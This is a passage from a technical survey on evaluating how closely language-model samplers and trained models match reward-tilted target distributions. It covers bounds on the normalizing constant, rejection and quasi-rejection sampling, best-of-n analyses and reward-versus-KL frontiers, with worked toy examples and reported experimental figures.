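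The other source of exact samples is text written by the base model, with one part treated as a draw from the posterior given the rest. Suppose the base model writes 25 tokens and the evaluator hides the first 15. The target is the distribution of the hidden tokens given the ten visible ones. The hidden tokens are an exact sample from this target, because drawing the whole text at once is equivalent to drawing the ending first and then drawing the opening from its distribution given that ending. Rejection sampling would be impractical here, since the base model would have to write the same ten tokens again by chance.

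This method gives one exact sample per task, but the evaluator can't choose the task because the ending has to be one that the base model wrote. In 2015, Grosse and colleagues could likewise bound log Z from above only for data simulated from their statistical model. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) added a protocol for checking whether results on simulated data are relevant to real data. An evaluator of a language model would need a similar check before applying results on base-model endings to endings that people wrote.

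The error is harder to bound from above when the tilt is strong. Zhao and colleagues also tried raising the classifier's probability to the power of 10, which corresponds to a reward of log φ(x) and β = 0.1. They state that exact samples, and so the upper bound, are then unavailable. Rejection sampling is still valid, because φ(x)¹⁰ is between 0 and 1, but it accepts a text with φ(x) = 0.5 once in 1,024 attempts instead of once in two, and for many targets it would be impractically slow. For these stronger tilts, they showed sample texts but did not report divergences.

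Without an exact sample from the target, the evaluator has only the lower bound on log Z, apart from a loose upper bound set by the largest possible reward. The lower bound on log Z gives a lower bound on the reverse KL, so the evaluator can show that a model is at least a certain distance from the target but not that it is close.

The seeded runs need exact samples from the target. If the evaluator instead seeds plain importance sampling with texts from the proposal, the seeded runs are equivalent to ordinary runs, and the average gap is zero regardless of the model's quality. A correct proof from a textbook is also not a valid seed, because it was not sampled from the target.

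### Measurements on small models in 2024

Zhao and colleagues first tested the bounds on a hard filter. The base model was TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, and a ten-token story opening passed if a toxicity classifier scored it above a strict threshold. Getting one exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Plain importance sampling from the base model generally found no passing text, so its lower bound stayed near −36 nats, roughly the logarithm of the constant 10⁻¹⁶ that the researchers had added to the filter to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

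Sequential Monte Carlo with learned twists did much better. With the base model as proposal, the two bounds eventually met as K grew. The twist-induced proposal needed a K orders of magnitude smaller. That proposal already contained the information in the twists, so resampling made no noticeable difference and plain importance sampling worked equally well.

They then compared six ways of approximating a target. Four learned twists and used the twist-induced proposal. These were the contrastive method described above; an RL method, which makes the twists at successive steps consistent with each other; SIXO, which trains a classifier to tell target openings from base-model openings; and FUDGE, which predicts the final score from a partial text. The other two trained a proposal directly, distributional policy gradient (DPG) by minimizing the forward KL and PPO by minimizing the reverse KL.

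In the story task, the tilt was now the classifier's probability, and the texts were 20 tokens long. In the review task, GPT-2 Medium generated ten tokens of a product review, and the tilt was a classifier's probability of a one-star rating. In the infilling task, TinyStories generated 15 tokens to come before a given ten-token ending. All figures are in nats per text.

| Method | Stories, reverse | Stories, forward | Reviews, reverse | Reviews, forward | Infilling, reverse | Infilling, forward |
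|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| RL twists | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| SIXO twists | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE twists | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

On the stories, PPO had the lowest reverse KL, but contrastive twists and DPG both had a lower forward KL, as their training objectives would suggest. The margins are small, and the two divergences add up to between 2.18 and 2.30 for all three methods. On the reviews, contrastive twists had the lowest KL in both directions, and PPO's results varied widely between training runs.

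For the story and review tasks, Zhao and colleagues bounded log Z with 500 samples at a time and used the midpoint of the bounds for all methods. They averaged the remaining terms over 2,000 samples from each proposal and 2,000 exact target samples. The exact samples for the stories took several hours to collect. An error in the shared log Z cancels when methods are compared on the same KL, but it shifts the reverse and forward KLs in opposite directions. PPO's forward KL on the stories exceeds its reverse KL by 0.34, and an error of 0.17 in log Z could produce that gap. The reported bounds were generally tight, so an error that large is unlikely.

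The infilling divergences are many times larger. One network had to handle a different target for every ending, and the figures are averages over 2,000 endings. DPG was best in both directions, probably because it could train on exact samples, which are readily available in this task. PPO learned only from its own samples. On a shorter task, with two tokens before a one-token ending, DPG's divergences fell to 0.16 (reverse) and 0.14 (forward). PPO's were 0.52 and 1.09, so most of its remaining error came from failing to cover parts of the target.

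A separate test compared training on exact target samples with training on the same number of approximate ones. For DPG on the stories, exact samples reduced the forward KL from 2.48 to 1.50. On the reviews the benefit was smaller, and contrastive twists did slightly better with approximate samples.

### Few uses on larger models

Few published studies appear to use two-sided bounds on larger language models. Loula and colleagues ran sequential Monte Carlo on models of up to 70 billion parameters but report only the lower bound. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, reuse contrastive twist learning to find low-reward texts during training, but state that they deal only with sampling, not estimating the normalizing constant.

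*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) extends learned twists to diffusion models, including some that generate text by gradually removing noise. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) still lists learned twists as future work. *SPECS* (2025) proves an upper bound on the KL divergence from a sequential Monte Carlo sampler to the tilted target, and the bound shrinks as the number of samples grows. However, it includes the square of a largest-to-smallest ratio that could be enormous under a strong tilt, so it can't replace measuring a particular sampler.

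The closest recent parallel is the evaluation of continuous diffusion language models, where the unknown is instead the probability of a single text. That probability is an intractable integral over hidden variables, and evaluators usually report a one-sided bound on it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Open CDLM* that such bounds can rank two models in the wrong order, because one may be looser than the other. Drawing more samples of the hidden variables tightens the bound, as a larger K does here, but the remaining looseness can still differ between models.

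Exact samples are scarce, which is probably why two-sided bounds have not spread to reinforcement learning with verifiers. When the base model solves a problem one time in ten, exact samples of the filtered target are easy to get, but the pass rate already gives Z. A second bound would be most useful on problems the model almost never solves, where there is seldom an exact sample to start from.

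## Acceptance rates as a measure of distance

The exact target texts in the previous section's experiments came from rejection sampling, which draws texts from a proposal and keeps some of them. The acceptance rate is the share kept. This rate is easy to measure, and it tends to fall as the proposal gets further from the target. How informative it is about the distance depends on the rule for keeping texts.

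### Exact rejection sampling

To sample from the target p with a proposal q, the sampler needs a number M at least as large as every importance weight P(x)/q(x). It draws a text x from q, accepts it with probability P(x)/(M · q(x)), and otherwise draws again. The probability of drawing x and then accepting it is

q(x) · P(x)/(M · q(x)) = P(x)/M

The probability of drawing a text x and accepting it is proportional to P(x), so the accepted texts follow the target exactly. Summing this probability over all texts gives an acceptance rate of Z/M, which is highest when M equals the largest weight.

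In the four-response example, the base model's weights are 1, 1, 4 and 4. With M = 4, the sampler always accepts the last two responses and accepts the first two a quarter of the time, so the overall acceptance rate is 1.6/4 = 0.4. With the trained model π as the proposal, the largest weight is 40 and the rate falls to 0.04. The fourth response makes up only one in a hundred draws from π, so the sampler has to discard nearly all draws of the other three to make it as common as each of them.

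When the reward is a filter and the proposal is the base model, every weight is 0 or 1 and M is 1. The sampler keeps the texts that pass, so the acceptance rate is Z and KL(p‖a) is −log Z. An acceptance rate of 0.0023 gives a KL of 6.1 nats, and each further tenfold drop in the rate adds 2.3 nats.

In general, the rate gives only an upper bound on the divergence. KL(p‖q) is an average of log(p(x)/q(x)), so it can't exceed the largest value of that logarithm, which is log(M/Z) when M is the largest weight. Hence

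KL(p‖q) ≤ −log(acceptance rate)

For the base model in the example, the bound is 0.92 and the true divergence is 0.22. For π, they are 3.22 and 0.64. A high acceptance rate in exact rejection sampling therefore proves that the proposal is close to the target, but a low rate may come from a few rare texts with very large weights. The proof also requires an M that bounds every weight. For the base model, M can be e^{r/β} at the highest possible reward. For a trained model, the largest weight is usually unknown, and the largest in a sample may be far smaller.

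Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, warn that exact sampling from the exponential tilt takes on the order of e^{R/β} draws from the base model, where R is the largest possible reward. This is the worst case, in which high-reward texts are so rare that the normalizing constant Z stays near 1. If the reward is 0 or 1 and a text from the base model earns a 1 with probability s, the acceptance rate is s + (1 − s)e^{−1/β}, which is never below s. Huang and colleagues avoid the exponential number of draws by changing the target to one that penalizes the chi-squared divergence from the base model instead of the KL divergence. A text's weight then grows linearly with its reward, so about R/β draws are enough, up to a logarithmic factor.

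### The acceptance rate as one part of the forward KL

When the target is a filter and a trained model is available, there is a simpler procedure: draw texts from π until one passes, and return it. Kim and colleagues build their method, GUARD, on this. Its acceptance rate is the trained model's pass rate s, and its outputs follow π₊, the trained model restricted to passing texts. Unlike exact rejection sampling, it leaves the odds among passing texts as π has them. They prove that

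KL(p‖π) = KL(p‖π₊) − log s

This is the formula used earlier to separate the pass rate from the shape error. It holds because, for any passing text x, π(x) = s · π₊(x), so log(p(x)/π(x)) equals log(p(x)/π₊(x)) − log s. The target produces only passing texts, so averaging both sides over the target gives the formula. Kim and colleagues also derive it from a version of Pythagoras' theorem with KL divergences in place of squared lengths. Among all distributions that produce only passing texts, π₊ is the closest to π, and the triangle formed by π, π₊ and p has its right angle at π₊.

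The sampler needs 1/s draws per text on average, so −log s is the logarithm of that number, and KL(p‖π₊) is the divergence that remains in the sampler's output. Neither term can be negative, so when the forward KL is small, the sampler needs few draws and its output has little remaining divergence. A low acceptance rate therefore means that π is far from the target. But π can also be far from the target when the acceptance rate is high, because KL(p‖π₊) may still be large.

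Suppose the filter in the toy example passes only the last two responses. The base model has an acceptance rate of 0.2 and a forward KL of 1.61, all of it from the acceptance rate. The trained model has an acceptance rate of 0.5, which contributes only 0.69, but 98% of its accepted responses are the third response. This imbalance adds 1.27, for a total of 1.97. Training made the sampler 2.5 times as fast but moved the model further from the target.

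The sampler that forces "amazing" into the last position is an extreme case, with an acceptance rate of 1 but a forward KL of 6.06 nats. The untrained base model has an acceptance rate of 0.0023 and almost the same forward KL, 6.07 nats. The divergences are so close because the word occurs naturally before the last position in the great majority of the target's texts, and the forced sampler generates those texts with exactly the base model's probability. In nearly all its runs, it generates an unrelated text and adds the word at the end.

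### Training against prompting

Kim and colleagues looked for proposals with a high acceptance rate and a small remaining divergence on two tasks. In the keyword task, Gemma-2B generated 30 tokens with no prompt, and the text had to contain "amazing". In the story task, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short stories continued a sad two-sentence opening, and a classifier had to give the last sentence a probability of joy above 0.98.

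They tried three methods. Prompting puts an instruction before the text, such as a request to include the word. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on base-model texts that passed the filter. DPG, the distribution-matching method compared earlier with PPO and learned twists, trains the model on its own samples.

The base model's low acceptance rate limits supervised fine-tuning. In the keyword task, a budget of 800,000 samples yields only about 1,840 training texts, and the fine-tuned model's progress levelled off. DPG starts from the same low rate, but its samples pass more often as the model improves. The best results came from training the model first on the passing texts among 10,000 prompted samples and then with DPG. In the keyword task, this combination gave a higher acceptance rate and a smaller remaining divergence than any model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

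Training raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416 on the keyword task, about 180-fold, and from 0.005 to 0.306 on the story task, about 60-fold. The acceptance term fell from 6.07 to 0.88 nats on the keyword task and from 5.30 to 1.18 nats on the story task. The reported remaining divergence for the keyword task is 0.633. If that figure and the rate of 0.416 belong to the same trained model, its forward KL was about 1.51 nats, and the acceptance term did not account for about two fifths of it.

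Prompting also raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the texts that passed were far from the target. The table compares the variety of texts after filtering. The two Self-BLEU columns measure overlap in word sequences of up to two and up to five words, and the similarity column gives the average cosine similarity between embeddings of random pairs of texts. Lower values mean more variety.

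| Task | Source of texts | Self-BLEU-2 | Self-BLEU-5 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Target | 0.315 | 0.032 | 0.365 |
| Keyword | Trained (DPG) | 0.342 | 0.040 | 0.372 |
| Keyword | Prompted | 0.438 | 0.156 | 0.488 |
| Story | Target | 0.744 | 0.337 | 0.876 |
| Story | Trained (DPG) | 0.753 | 0.344 | 0.868 |
| Story | Prompted | 0.827 | 0.554 | 0.956 |

The position of the keyword shows the same distortion more directly. In texts from the target and from the trained model, "amazing" appeared fairly evenly throughout. In prompted texts, which tended to be generic, it clustered near the start. The same was true of "restaurant" and "world". In the story task, prompted stories turned cheerful abruptly, soon after the sad opening. These checks are easy to run, but the evaluator has to guess which feature of the text a method might have distorted.

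The estimate of the remaining divergence doesn't depend on such a guess. Kim and colleagues averaged over exact target samples, the 2,300 or so mentioned earlier for the keyword task and about 5,000 for the story task, and used

KL(p‖π₊) = E_p[log(a(x)/π(x))] − log(Z/s)

Because the samples come from the target, a group of texts that π has dropped still appears in them in its proper proportion. With 2,300 samples, there is a 10% chance of missing a group that makes up 0.1% of the target. But the evaluator needs about a million base-model draws to collect these samples, even though users of the trained sampler no longer need those draws.

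### Capping the weight

GUARD leaves the odds among passing texts uncorrected, while exact rejection sampling corrects them fully, often at a prohibitive cost. Quasi-rejection sampling covers the range in between. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, drop the requirement that M bound every weight. For any positive M, their sampler accepts a text with probability

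min( 1, P(x)/(M · q(x)) )

The sampler always accepts a text whose weight is above M, but that isn't enough to make the text as common as it is under the target. The output follows the distribution

p_M(x) = min( P(x), M · q(x) ) / Z_M

where Z_M is the sum of the numerators. The acceptance rate is Z_M/M. As M grows, the rate falls and p_M approaches p. With a filter and a small enough M, the sampler accepts every passing text, as GUARD does.

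Eikema and colleagues prove a simple bound on the total variation distance between the output and the target. It is at most the target's probability of a text with weight above M:

TV(p, p_M) ≤ p( { x : P(x)/q(x) > M } )

Capping can only reduce the sum, so Z_M is at most Z, and every text below the cap is at least as common in the output as under the target. Only texts above the cap can be less common. The total shortfall in their probability is the total variation distance, which can't exceed the probability the target gives them.

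With π as the proposal in the toy example, the weights are 1.6, 1.6, 0.82 and 40, so only the fourth response is above the cap M = 1.6. The numerators are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.016, which sum to 1.216, and the acceptance rate is 1.216/1.6 = 0.76. The output distribution gives the first three responses 33% each and the fourth 1.3%. Its total variation distance from the target is 0.237, within the bound of 0.25.

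The distance for π with no rejection is 0.24, so discarding a quarter of the draws has barely changed it. The sampler no longer produces the third response too often, but it still almost never produces the fourth. A text x above the cap appears in the output with probability q(x) divided by the acceptance rate, so the sampler must discard 24 of every 25 draws to make the fourth response 25 times as common.

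### Comparing proposals by their curves

Lowering the acceptance rate in this way does at least move the output in the right direction. *Refined α-Divergence Variational Inference via Rejection Sampling* (2019) proves that capped rejection always improves the Rényi divergence to the target, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence. An evaluator can therefore plot the distance against the acceptance rate and compare whole curves. In the toy example, the total variation distances are:

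| Acceptance rate | Base model as proposal | Trained model as proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.240 |
| 0.76 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.233 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

With no rejection, the trained model is closer to the target. The curves cross at an acceptance rate of 0.76, and at lower rates the base model is the better proposal. The base model's errors are moderate and spread over all four responses, so a little rejection corrects them. Most of the trained model's error comes from one response that it almost never produces. Because of this difference, two models with similar distances can have very different curves. A curve that stays flat is a sign of mode dropping.

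Eikema and colleagues plotted such curves for GPT-2 small on a task where every text had to mention WikiLeaks. About one in 10,000 samples from the base model mentions it, so filtering those samples gives the exact target at that acceptance rate. A DPG-trained proposal reached a very small total variation distance at a higher acceptance rate. Five prompted proposals did worse, and some prompts worked much better than others.

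A second experiment used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on biographies. The target tilted this model so that every biography was about a scientist and half were about women. Only 0.14% of the base model's biographies were about female scientists, and a DPG-trained proposal raised this to 19.6%. With quasi-rejection sampling at an acceptance rate of 10%, 99.7% of the biographies were about scientists and 44.8% were about women. At an acceptance rate of 0.1%, the figures were 99.8% and 49.5%.

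At the 10% acceptance rate, these two proportions were already close to their goals, but the total variation distance from the target was still 0.27. It is much easier to match the features a target names than to match the full target distribution. The KL divergence from the base model was also a poor measure of distance from the target. As the acceptance rate fell, the KL divergence rose steeply and then gradually declined, while the distance from the target fell steadily.

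Other samplers also approach the target in the limit, but without such a curve. Independent Metropolis–Hastings, for example, starts with one text from the proposal, then repeatedly draws another and replaces the current text with a probability that depends on the ratio of their weights. The probability that this chain ends on a given text is hard to compute. Eikema (2026) writes in *A Sampling-Based Exploration of Neural Text Generation Models* that quasi-rejection sampling was meant to avoid this drawback of existing approximate samplers, whose quality is difficult to estimate.

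To compare quasi-rejection sampling with Metropolis–Hastings, Kim and colleagues sorted texts into ten bins by the position of "amazing" and measured the KL between the bin frequencies, which is a lower bound on the KL between the texts. They deliberately started from a poor proposal, with a divergence of about 2 nats remaining after filtering. To halve the binned KL, quasi-rejection sampling needed 1.36 times as much computation as plain filtering, and Metropolis–Hastings needed 10 times as much. Cutting it to a tenth took almost 10 times and 50 times as much, respectively.

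### Blind spots in the diagnostics

The figures in the toy table come from exact probabilities. In practice, Eikema and colleagues estimate Z, Z_M and the distance by importance sampling from the proposal, typically with a million samples. A later version of the work, *An Approximate Sampler for Energy-Based Models with Divergence Diagnostics* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2022), states the diagnostics for f-divergences in general, which include the KL divergence and total variation. All of these estimates have the same weakness as the estimates of Z, because they can't include texts that the proposal didn't produce.

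In the 61% of 50-sample runs from π that miss the fourth response, no observed weight exceeds the cap of M = 1.6, so the estimated bound and the estimated distance are both zero. The evaluator would conclude that the sampler is exact even though its output almost entirely misses a quarter of the target. The estimated acceptance rate is still 0.76, as it should be. The acceptance rate is an average of a quantity that never exceeds 1, so a response that appears once in a hundred draws can't change it much.

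The same problem affects a third experiment by Eikema and colleagues, on paraphrasing. The target was GPT-2 restricted to sentences whose embeddings closely matched the original's, and the proposal was a translation model that turned a German translation back into English. At an acceptance rate of one in 100,000, the estimated total variation distances for three sentences were 0.20, 0.42 and nearly zero. But the translation model sampled only from its 30 most likely tokens at each step, so it could not produce some of the target's paraphrases, and the estimates of Z and the distance omit them. The value near zero therefore shows a close match only to the part of the target that the proposal could produce.

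In a check on the keyword and biography tasks, the features had the predicted frequencies in 50,000 texts drawn with quasi-rejection sampling. This confirms the arithmetic, but the new texts came from the same proposal, so they would be missing the same groups as the earlier ones.

There is one setting of M at which the acceptance rate measures the distance from the proposal to the target directly. If M = Z, the sampler accepts with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), and the average of this over the proposal is

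Σ min( p(x), q(x) ) = 1 − TV(p, q)

So the share of texts rejected equals the total variation distance. In the toy example, Z happens to equal 1.6, the cap used above, and the rejection rate of 0.24 is the distance between π and the target.

This measurement needs an accurate estimate of Z, preferably from a different proposal. With Z = 1.6 from base-model samples, a run from π that misses the fourth response still gives 0.24. With the run's own estimate of 1.21, it gives 0.16. A 10% error in Z changes the result by up to 0.07, so the method can detect large distances but can't confirm very small ones unless Z is accurate.

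### Capped weights in the analysis of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. Huang and colleagues analyse it with a measure of how much of a target lies above a cap. Their cap applies to the normalized ratio p(x)/q(x), so it equals M/Z in the notation above. Calling it m, the measure is

E_m(p‖q) = Σ max( 0, p(x) − m · q(x) )

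E_m is the part of the target's probability that capping removes. At m = 1 it equals the total variation distance between p and q. The acceptance rate of the capped sampler is (1 − E_m)/m, which in the example is again (1 − 0.24)/1 = 0.76. E_m is also an upper bound on the distance between the sampler's output and the target. In the example this bound is 0.24, slightly tighter than the earlier bound of 0.25.

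A sampler with a limited budget may have to stop after N draws without accepting anything. Huang and colleagues assume that it then returns one more unfiltered draw, and they show that its total variation distance from the target is at most

E_m + ½ · exp( −N(1 − E_m)/m )

They also prove a limit that applies to every method of choosing one text from N draws. If N is smaller than the smallest m at which E_m falls to ε, the output is more than ε away from the target. To get within 0.05 of the target in the toy example, any such method needs at least 20 draws from π but may need only three from the base model. This minimum reflects how many draws it takes to repair a model's errors, and it separates the two models far more clearly than their distances of 0.24 and 0.30 do.

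The best-of-n analysis uses the capped sampler only as a hypothetical comparison. Given the same N draws, best-of-n returns the text with the highest reward, so its reward is at least as high as that of the text the capped sampler would pick. If N is large enough for the capped sampler to approximate the target closely, the reward of best-of-n must be nearly as high as the target's, or higher. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a simple version of this result for rewards between 0 and 1, using the coverage defined earlier. If coverage at level M is at most ½ and N is at least 2M · log(1/ε), the average reward of best-of-n falls short of the target's by no more than the coverage plus ε.

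This guarantee applies to reward, not distance. With the base model in the toy example, M just above 2.5 and ε = 0.1, twelve draws are enough to guarantee an average reward of at least 0.4, compared with the target's 0.5. Best-of-12 averages 0.93, because it returns a response with reward 1 whenever it draws one. Its total variation distance from the target is 0.43, which is larger than the base model's.

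The bound of Huang and colleagues also covers rewards from an imperfect model of quality. In that case, it has an extra term that grows with the square root of N, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a text that the reward model badly overrates. They observed this effect on grade-school mathematics problems with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, lowered its accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single response.

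## Plotting expected reward against divergence from the base model

Researchers often compare training methods by plotting average reward on the vertical axis against KL divergence from the base model on the horizontal axis. Each trained model is a point, and the checkpoints of a training run form a path that starts at the base model. Researchers usually consider a higher point at the same KL better. The plot also gives information about how far a model is from a target, because the reward-tilted targets form a curve that no model can rise above.

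### The best attainable curve

Rearranging the earlier formula for the reverse KL gives, for any model π and any β,

E_π[r] = β · log Z + β · KL(π‖a) − β · KL(π‖p)

The last term can only lower the reward, so every model lies on or below the line with slope β and intercept β · log Z, and only the target p lies on it. No model with the same KL from the base model as p, or a smaller one, can have a higher expected reward, because its point would be above the line.

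Each β has its own line and its own target, and together the targets trace the best attainable curve, or frontier. The frontier touches each line at its target and never rises above the line, so its slope there is β. Near the target, a small increase in KL raises the expected reward by at most β times that increase. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the model with the highest expected reward within a fixed KL limit is unique and is a tilted target. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives a similar proof, with β chosen so that the target's KL equals the limit.

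These are some points on the frontier in the four-response example:

| β | Expected reward | KL from the base |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (base model) | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1.44 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.24 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | 1.61 |

The curve rises steeply at first and flattens as β shrinks. It ends at the filtered target, whose KL is −log 0.2, or 1.61 nats. Increasing the KL beyond that does not raise the expected reward. The 2.8-nat limit for the science word list in the GPT-2 comparison was an endpoint of this kind.

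### Excess KL and the distance to the target

Solving the same equation for KL(π‖p) shows that the reverse KL is the horizontal distance from the model's point to the line for β. If the model and the target have the same reward, the line passes through the target at that height, so the distance is the model's KL from the base minus the target's. This is the identity derived earlier for equal rewards, and it gives 0.298 nats in the example. Yang and colleagues use its general form in a proof.

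Even when the training β is unknown, a model's horizontal distance to the frontier equals its reverse KL to the nearest tilted target. This holds because the reverse KL from a fixed model to the target, as β varies, is smallest where the target's expected reward equals the model's.

A model can have a zero gap and still not match a given target. The untrained base model, for example, lies exactly on the frontier, but its reverse KL to the target at β = 0.72 is 0.193. To judge a model against that target, an evaluator has to measure the model's distance to the line.

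The vertical gap is harder to interpret. At a KL of 0.521, the frontier's reward is 0.67, so π is 0.17 short. Dividing that shortfall by the frontier's slope there, 0.48, gives 0.36, which is π's reverse KL to the target with the same KL from the base model. Where the tilt is strong, the slope is small, so a slight shortfall in reward can correspond to a large KL from the target. At β = 0.1, a model 0.03 short would be 0.3 nats from the target.

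With many prompts, evaluators usually average both axes. The frontier for these averages uses the same β on every prompt, not the same KL, and the average excess KL equals the average reverse KL. The plot is therefore more informative than average reward alone. For example, the earlier model that passed 94% of the time on the prompt where the target passes 50%, and 50% where the target passes 94%, has the same average reward as the target. But even if it keeps the base model's relative probabilities among passing texts and among failing ones, its average KL from the base model is 0.76 nats and the targets' is 0.15, so the plot shows a gap of 0.61 nats.

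### Drawing the frontier from base samples

An evaluator can draw the frontier without training anything. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, do this by reweighting samples from the base model. For each prompt, the evaluator draws n texts, scores them, and gives text i the weight

w_i = e^{r_i/β} / Σ_j e^{r_j/β}

The weighted average reward estimates the target's expected reward. Dividing it by β and subtracting the estimated log Z gives an estimate of the target's KL divergence from the base model. The same samples work for every β, so the evaluator can trace the whole curve by reweighting them.

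Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that the target's reward gain over the base model equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences between them. In the example, the gain is 0.72 · (0.223 + 0.193) = 0.30, which is the rise from 0.2 to 0.5. When the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the frontier is exactly σ · √(2 · KL). This matches the older view that the gain grows with the square root of the KL, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their formula as disproving. Their formula is more general, but the square root remains a good approximation when rewards are roughly normal.

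Reweighting fails when the tilt is strong, because it can't produce texts absent from the sample. The estimated reward can't exceed the best reward in the sample, and the estimated KL can't exceed log n. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used 8,192 responses per prompt, which caps the estimated KL at 9.0 nats. The estimate becomes unreliable well below that cap. At an estimated KL of 7 nats, the weights are about as concentrated as equal weights on seven responses.

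Suppose the base model passes a filter once in a thousand attempts, and the evaluator draws 100 texts for each of many such prompts. Only 9.5% of the prompts yield a passing text. The estimated curve therefore stops at an average reward of 0.095 however small β is, while the true frontier reaches a reward of 1 at a divergence of 6.9 nats.

Averaged over repeated draws of n base texts, each estimated point lies on or below the true frontier. This is because a sampler that draws n base texts and returns text i with probability w_i does at least as well as the averaged estimate, and no sampler can be above the true frontier. The sampler's expected reward equals the expected value of the estimated reward, and its KL from the base is at most the expected value of the estimated KL, since ignoring the texts it did not return can't increase a divergence. If a trained model appears clearly above the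 estimated frontier, the likely cause is too few base samples.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues plotted the frontier for a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n sampling came close to it, but models trained with PPO and GRPO were well below it. The bias just described makes models look closer to the frontier than they are, so it can't explain the gap for PPO and GRPO, but it could make best-of-n look too close at high KL.

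### Where best-of-n lies

For best-of-n, many papers calculate the KL divergence on the horizontal axis with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n instead of measuring it. At n = 16, this gives 1.84 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound. If there are only two possible responses, both equally likely, and one is better, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

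The formula is accurate when all texts have different rewards and the same text rarely appears twice among the n samples. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely text. If no text is more likely than one in a million, the error is at most about 0.0005 nats at n = 16. For prompts with short, predictable answers, such as a request for the capital of France, Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at about n = 20. They propose an estimator that also uses the base model's probability of the returned text. Its value never exceeds the formula's and was close to the true KL in their tests.

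The formula also overestimates KL when responses tie in reward, which matters for 0/1 verifiers. In the four-response example, best-of-16 returns a response with reward 1 in 97% of cases. Its true KL is 1.44 nats, and it lies exactly on the frontier because choosing at random among tied responses preserves their odds under the base model. An evaluator who used the formula would plot it 0.39 nats too far to the right and wrongly report a gap from the frontier.

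### When best-of-n and the tilted target coincide

Best-of-n multiplies a text's base probability by roughly n · F^{n−1}, where F is the share of base samples that score no higher, while the tilt multiplies it by e^{r/β}/Z. The two factors agree only if log F is linear in the reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves this for single-step outputs with no tied rewards, showing that the best-of-n distribution equals a tilted target exactly when the reward's distance below its maximum follows an exponential distribution. This condition does not apply to the binary example because its rewards are tied.

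They prove that the KL between the two distributions, divided by the text's length, goes to zero as the text gets longer, assuming that each token depends on a limited context and that the reward adds up over neighbouring steps. Yang and colleagues had a similar result for independent tokens. These results explain little about best-of-16, because n has to grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens requires e^{10}, or about 22,000, samples. The KL for the whole text can also keep growing even when the KL per token goes to zero.

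Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, get closer to the frontier with a small change. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of samples at random: one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. It then returns the best sample. If the base model's rewards are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the returned reward x has density

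(μx + 1) · e^{μ(x − 1)}

The second factor is an exponential tilt with β = 1/μ, and the first changes it only slightly. In a numerical evaluation, the KL divergence from the base model was at most 0.007 nats higher than for the tilted target with the same expected reward. By the excess-KL identity, this excess equals the reverse KL to that target.

Plain best-of-n is already close under the same assumption. Its gap is largest at n = 3, at 0.023 nats, and shrinks to 0.002 nats by n = 16. Best-of-Poisson's practical advantage is that μ can take any positive value, so it can reach points between those of best-of-2 and best-of-3.

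Both figures depend heavily on the assumption that rewards are uniformly distributed. Khalaf and colleagues justify it by replacing each reward with its percentile among base samples, but this changes the target to one tilted by percentile. A model's average percentile is its win rate against the base model, so the near-optimality result applies to win rate. With normally distributed rewards and the original target, best-of-16 has an excess KL of 0.28 nats. Best-of-Poisson also uses only the ranking of the samples, so it can't correct for this. *ExpBoN* (2026) describes a variant of best-of-n that does approach the original target. The variant's expected reward never exceeds the target's, and the shortfall shrinks exponentially as n grows.

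### Mode dropping barely moves the point

The gap on the plot is a reverse KL, so a model can stop covering part of the target while its point on the plot hardly moves. Suppose π's probability for the fourth response falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the third response gains the difference. The reward stays at 0.5 and the excess KL rises only from 0.298 to 0.346, while the forward KL rises from 0.64 to 1.78. If the fourth response's probability falls to zero, the forward KL becomes infinite, but the excess KL rises only to 0.347.

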